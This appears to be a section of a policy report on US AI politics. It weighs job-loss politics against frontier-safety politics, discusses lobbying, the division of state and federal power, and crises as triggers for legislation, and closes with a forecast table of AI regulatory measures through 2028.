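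Fear of losing jobs is easier to turn into votes than fear of losing control of AI, because the economy is already an issue people vote on. An insurance clerk who expects software to replace her can express that worry by voting on the economy. Someone who worries about rogue AI agents has no such established issue to vote on, except perhaps national security.

Fear of losing a job to AI is widespread, though surveys may exaggerate it. In March, 56% of Blue Rose's respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose their job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes job losses to AI. Mentioning AI seems to have raised the first figure.

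Politicians can gain from this fear without restricting AI or job replacement. Blue Rose combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example message promises a new job to anyone AI replaces, income protection up to $250,000, and guaranteed healthcare and housing, all paid for by companies and billionaires, but it would not stop employers from automating jobs. If candidates copy the messages that test best, they will campaign on compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI.

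Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation have not so far featured prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. They suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, but in their experiment, campaigning on AI brought optimists and pessimists closer together because each message had more effect on people who began with the opposite view. Parties may also hesitate to commit themselves while nobody knows who will win and lose from AI.

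### Why majorities often fail to produce law

Public support raises the chance of a new law only modestly. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies with what the government later did. Changes favored by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, and those favored by 80% happened about 43% of the time.

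Gilens and Page also concluded that wealthy people and organised interests had much more influence than average citizens, which other researchers dispute. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of policies, and that the rich won only 53% of the disagreements. This dispute does not affect the figures for how often majorities get the policy changes they want.

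State governments are not reliably more responsive. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion about half the time. Matches were more common on salient issues, so a cause that ranks 29th is at a disadvantage.

A very popular proposal can fail even after a shocking event. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. Many voters who opposed gun control chose candidates on that issue alone, while most supporters of background checks had other priorities.

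Support for AI safety rules is similarly broad and shallow. The 86% who told Quinnipiac they support independent safety standards will not necessarily punish a senator who votes against such standards. They also do not all support the same bill, and any real bill has drawbacks that the survey question left out.

Democrats won the midterms and will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026), which improves the prospects of AI legislation. The largest obstacle is still President Trump's veto, which he can use until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The veto probably rules out an automation tax, but not a safety bill with Republican sponsors.

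### Who pays, and who organises?

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A law is easiest to pass when a small group gains a lot and everyone else pays a little. Suppose banning AI from a profession would be worth $5,000 a year to each of its 10,000 members and would cost each of the state's 10 million residents $6 a year. The residents would lose $60 million in total and the profession would gain only $50 million, but the ban could still pass because few residents would call a legislator about $6.

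By contrast, limits on frontier models would benefit everybody if they prevented a catastrophe, but a few very rich companies would bear most of the visible cost. Such laws usually need a determined campaigner or a crisis to pass. A general automation tax is even harder to pass, because every employer that automates would pay it, while many of the workers it would protect do not know they are at risk.

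The companies can spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The group could spend $100 million as $5 million on each of 20 House races, whereas spreading it across all 435 would leave about $230,000 for each, which rarely changes a result. Heavy spending in a few races may persuade other politicians that an AI bill is not worth the risk.

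But the industry is divided over rules for frontier AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The heads of several leading companies have endorsed slower development, at least in principle. Employers are less likely to disagree with each other about a general limit on automation, since hardly any would gain from one.

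Some people who want fast AI progress might also accept a mild frontier limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has made a similar argument. Leicht warns that companies could easily game such limits. Such limits could also speed up job replacement by making AI cheaper to adopt. The frontier limit the industry would accept most easily may therefore be one of the worst for workers.

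### Fifty states and one Congress

States can limit job replacement one occupation at a time, which gives supporters many chances to succeed. If each of the 50 states had a 5% chance of banning AI from an occupation in a given year, and they decided independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one state would pass a ban that year. With the same 5% chance each year, Congress would take 20 years on average to pass one.

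Occupational licensing, which made the therapy bans easy to write, covers about a fifth of American workers. The Argument predicts that the politics of AI will change when AI disrupts professions with strict credentials, lobbyists and unions that are ready to fight. Software engineers tend to admire people who leave to start companies, so they are unlikely protectionists, and they are much less organised than doctors, lawyers and teachers.

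These advantages do not help most workers. Fewer than 10% of Americans live in the seven states that ban AI therapy, and many of the clerks and programmers most exposed to AI need no licence. A state can protect its therapists and lorry drivers because they serve people there, but office work can move. A company that cannot automate its call centre in one state can often close it and automate the work in another.

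Congress could take this power away from the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. Trump has kept pressing for a single national standard. The three main frontier AI bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, so states will probably keep most of their freedom for the next two years.

States have less power over frontier development. A large state such as California can regulate companies that are based or sell there, but a legal limit on training could push research elsewhere. The federal government can already restrict frontier models through export controls, which it used to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A president can act within days, without a vote in Congress, and reverse the decision just as quickly. Limits on frontier development can therefore take effect much faster than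 limits on job replacement, but they may not last.

A long slowdown also needs other countries to take part. In June, Anthropic said a real pause would require major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Even agreement among American companies is difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman took employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept the same one.

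On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, though he called the chances "very low". A pause that bound China would remove one of his earlier objections, that authoritarian states might build AI first.

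Amodei thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, and export controls, better security and action against distillation would slow China. He also expects China to slow its own developers somewhat, because the Communist Party may see AI as a political threat, as it did its technology companies. The United States and China could negotiate on narrow subjects such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China. This version needs less trust than a pause, but much of it depends on slowing China, which Chinese leaders have strong reasons to resist.

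### Limits that inspectors can check

Rules about things an inspector can observe are easier to enforce than rules that depend on an employer's motive. An inspector can check whether a freight train has two people on board or whether a clinic's therapist is human. Enforcing a limit on "layoffs caused by AI" requires finding out why a company cut jobs, and employers have good reasons to cite another cause. This favours staffing mandates and occupational bans over general layoff limits, even though general limits would cover more workers.

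Officials can count the chips in a data centre, but it is harder to see how the company uses them. A developer could describe an experiment for its next model as safety research, or use many small runs instead of one large one. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to enforce, because someone has to decide when a new model is substantially helping to build the next. Embedded evaluators could check this if the law gave them access and protected their independence. They would have few frontier companies to inspect, whereas limits on job replacement could apply to millions of US employers.

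### Will jobs slow AI before safety does?

Shortly after Amodei's September essay, Weinberg published a newsletter titled *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. The title suggests that the safety debate overlooks the politics that matter. The missing problem may be employment. On this view, laid-off workers and their unions will restrain AI long before people who fear rogue agents do.

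A remark by Amodei in early December seems to support the idea, but news outlets paraphrased it differently. According to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese newsflash, he said that deployment may need to slow because of employment risks. In EconoTimes' version, employment risks may limit the speed of deployment in the United States. The first is close to a recommendation, while the second is a prediction about what others will do. Both concern deployment, so even if he is right, fear for jobs could slow the use of AI in offices without slowing the development of new models.

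Efforts to protect jobs have already produced more binding limits than efforts to slow AI capability. No law restricts the speed of frontier training, but states have barred AI from some occupations and dockworkers have kept fully automated machinery out of their ports. Layoffs also happen every month and in every congressional district, so job loss will remain a political issue between elections.

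But gradual job losses rarely create a moment when politicians have to act. The job cuts that employers blamed on AI from January to November amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Graduates who can't find work don't know which company would have hired them without AI, and they have no union. If unemployment rises sharply, extending benefits is a more familiar response than restricting technology, and it upsets fewer employers.

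A safety incident can be tied to a specific date, company and cause. In the two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, the largest developers signed an accord with the White House, and Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Other events also contributed to all three. The break-in did little damage, so a more harmful incident could have a much larger effect.

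A crisis can revive a stalled bill, as the history of drug regulation shows. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to reform the American drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. By mid-1962, opponents had greatly weakened his bill. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and that a cautious US official had kept it off the American market. Within three months, Congress unanimously passed a law that required companies to prove that new drugs work but left out Kefauver's main ideas for lowering prices.

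Sandy Hook shows that a shock does not always lead to regulation. When thalidomide became a scandal in 1962, the public had just seen what a regulator could prevent, and the drug companies had no large group of voters behind them, as opponents of gun control do in gun owners. AI companies have a lot of money and more than a billion users, but few people are likely to vote against a politician for delaying the next model. An AI disaster might therefore have an effect closer to thalidomide's, at least if investigators could show that a rule would have prevented it.

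Leicht expects the United States to try to pace AI soon, either because harmful incidents continue or because the speed of progress alarms politicians. He thinks Congress and the president might act even without a deal with China. He warns that without a careful plan, they may use blunt methods, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning the deployment of new models. A deployment ban would also slow job replacement, though that would not be its purpose.

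Local opposition to data centres could restrain AI before either movement succeeds. Large majorities of midterm voters opposed building them in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Local officials can refuse planning permission without taking a position on alignment or unemployment. If enough of them refuse, both AI research and adoption will slow.

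Political pressure over jobs will therefore probably produce more limits than pressure over safety, but any limits adopted for safety will probably be stronger. Worker protections are likely to build up gradually, one state or contract at a time. A limit on frontier AI may never be adopted, or it may be adopted within weeks of a disaster.

### Forecasts and prospects

Amodei's "very low" and Leicht's "near future" are forecasts without numbers or exact deadlines. A useful forecast also needs a precise question. The answer to "Will a leading American developer pause frontier training in 2026?" is already yes, because OpenAI did so voluntarily in September. A yes to "Will US law forbid training above a compute limit for at least six months before 2029?" is far less likely. "Will a state restrict AI layoffs?" is also unclear unless it specifies whether a notice period counts.

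Most of the chance of a strong frontier law comes from the possibility of a serious AI disaster. If we guess that the chance of a disaster by the end of 2028 is 25%, and assume that Congress would impose a speed limit with 40% probability after a disaster and 3% without one, the total chance is about 12%. Ten of those 12 points come from the disaster case. If a disaster were twice as likely, the total would be about 22%.

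The ratings below are judgements based on the factors in this section, not results from a prediction market or expert panel. They cover the United States until the end of 2028, unless a row gives a different place or date. "Very likely" means a chance above 80%, "likely" 60–80%, "about even" 40–60%, "unlikely" 10–40% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The support figures come from different questions asked of different groups.

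| Measure | Public support | Present status | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier limits** | | | |
| Disclosure or testing laws in more states | 86% for independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | California's law in force; New York's starts in January 2027 | Very likely |
| Mandatory federal testing | 71% for a bill requiring tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | Several bills; voluntary reviews | About even |
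| Federal approval before every advanced release | No close match among the polls | MONITOR Act proposed; White House has restricted some models | Unlikely as a law; further case-by-case restrictions likely |
| Legal limit on the speed of capability growth | 47% chose slowing down from four options (Quinnipiac) | SAFE AI Act in draft | Unlikely, and mostly dependent on an incident |
| Verified global pause that includes China | Just under two-thirds for an immediate pause with no alternative offered (Future of Life Institute) | No treaty | Very unlikely |
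| **Limits on replacing workers** | | | |
| AI layoff reporting in more states | Nearly 75% for government action to prevent AI job losses (Ipsos) | New York and Connecticut; California has passed a law | Very likely |
| More state bans in licensed occupations | No majority for any ban tested (The Argument) | AI therapy banned in seven states | Very likely, but for few workers |
| New staffing mandates in some states | 81% want both a human and AI to read medical scans (Quinnipiac) | Human review of some insurance decisions; train crews | Likely |
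| Federal tax on replacing workers | 69% of working-class voters, if it funds support for the unemployed (Working Families Power) | No such tax; Casar's related tax on AI proposed | Very unlikely before 2029 |
| National cap on jobs replaced by machines | 58% in 2017 (Pew) | None | Very unlikely |
| **Measures outside both groups** | | | |
| More local halts to data-centre building | 61% oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | Some local moratoria | Very likely |
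| Larger federal benefits or retraining for displaced workers | 84% of working-class voters for free training (Working Families Power) | Wyden's bill pending | Unlikely in a strong labour market; likely in a deep recession |
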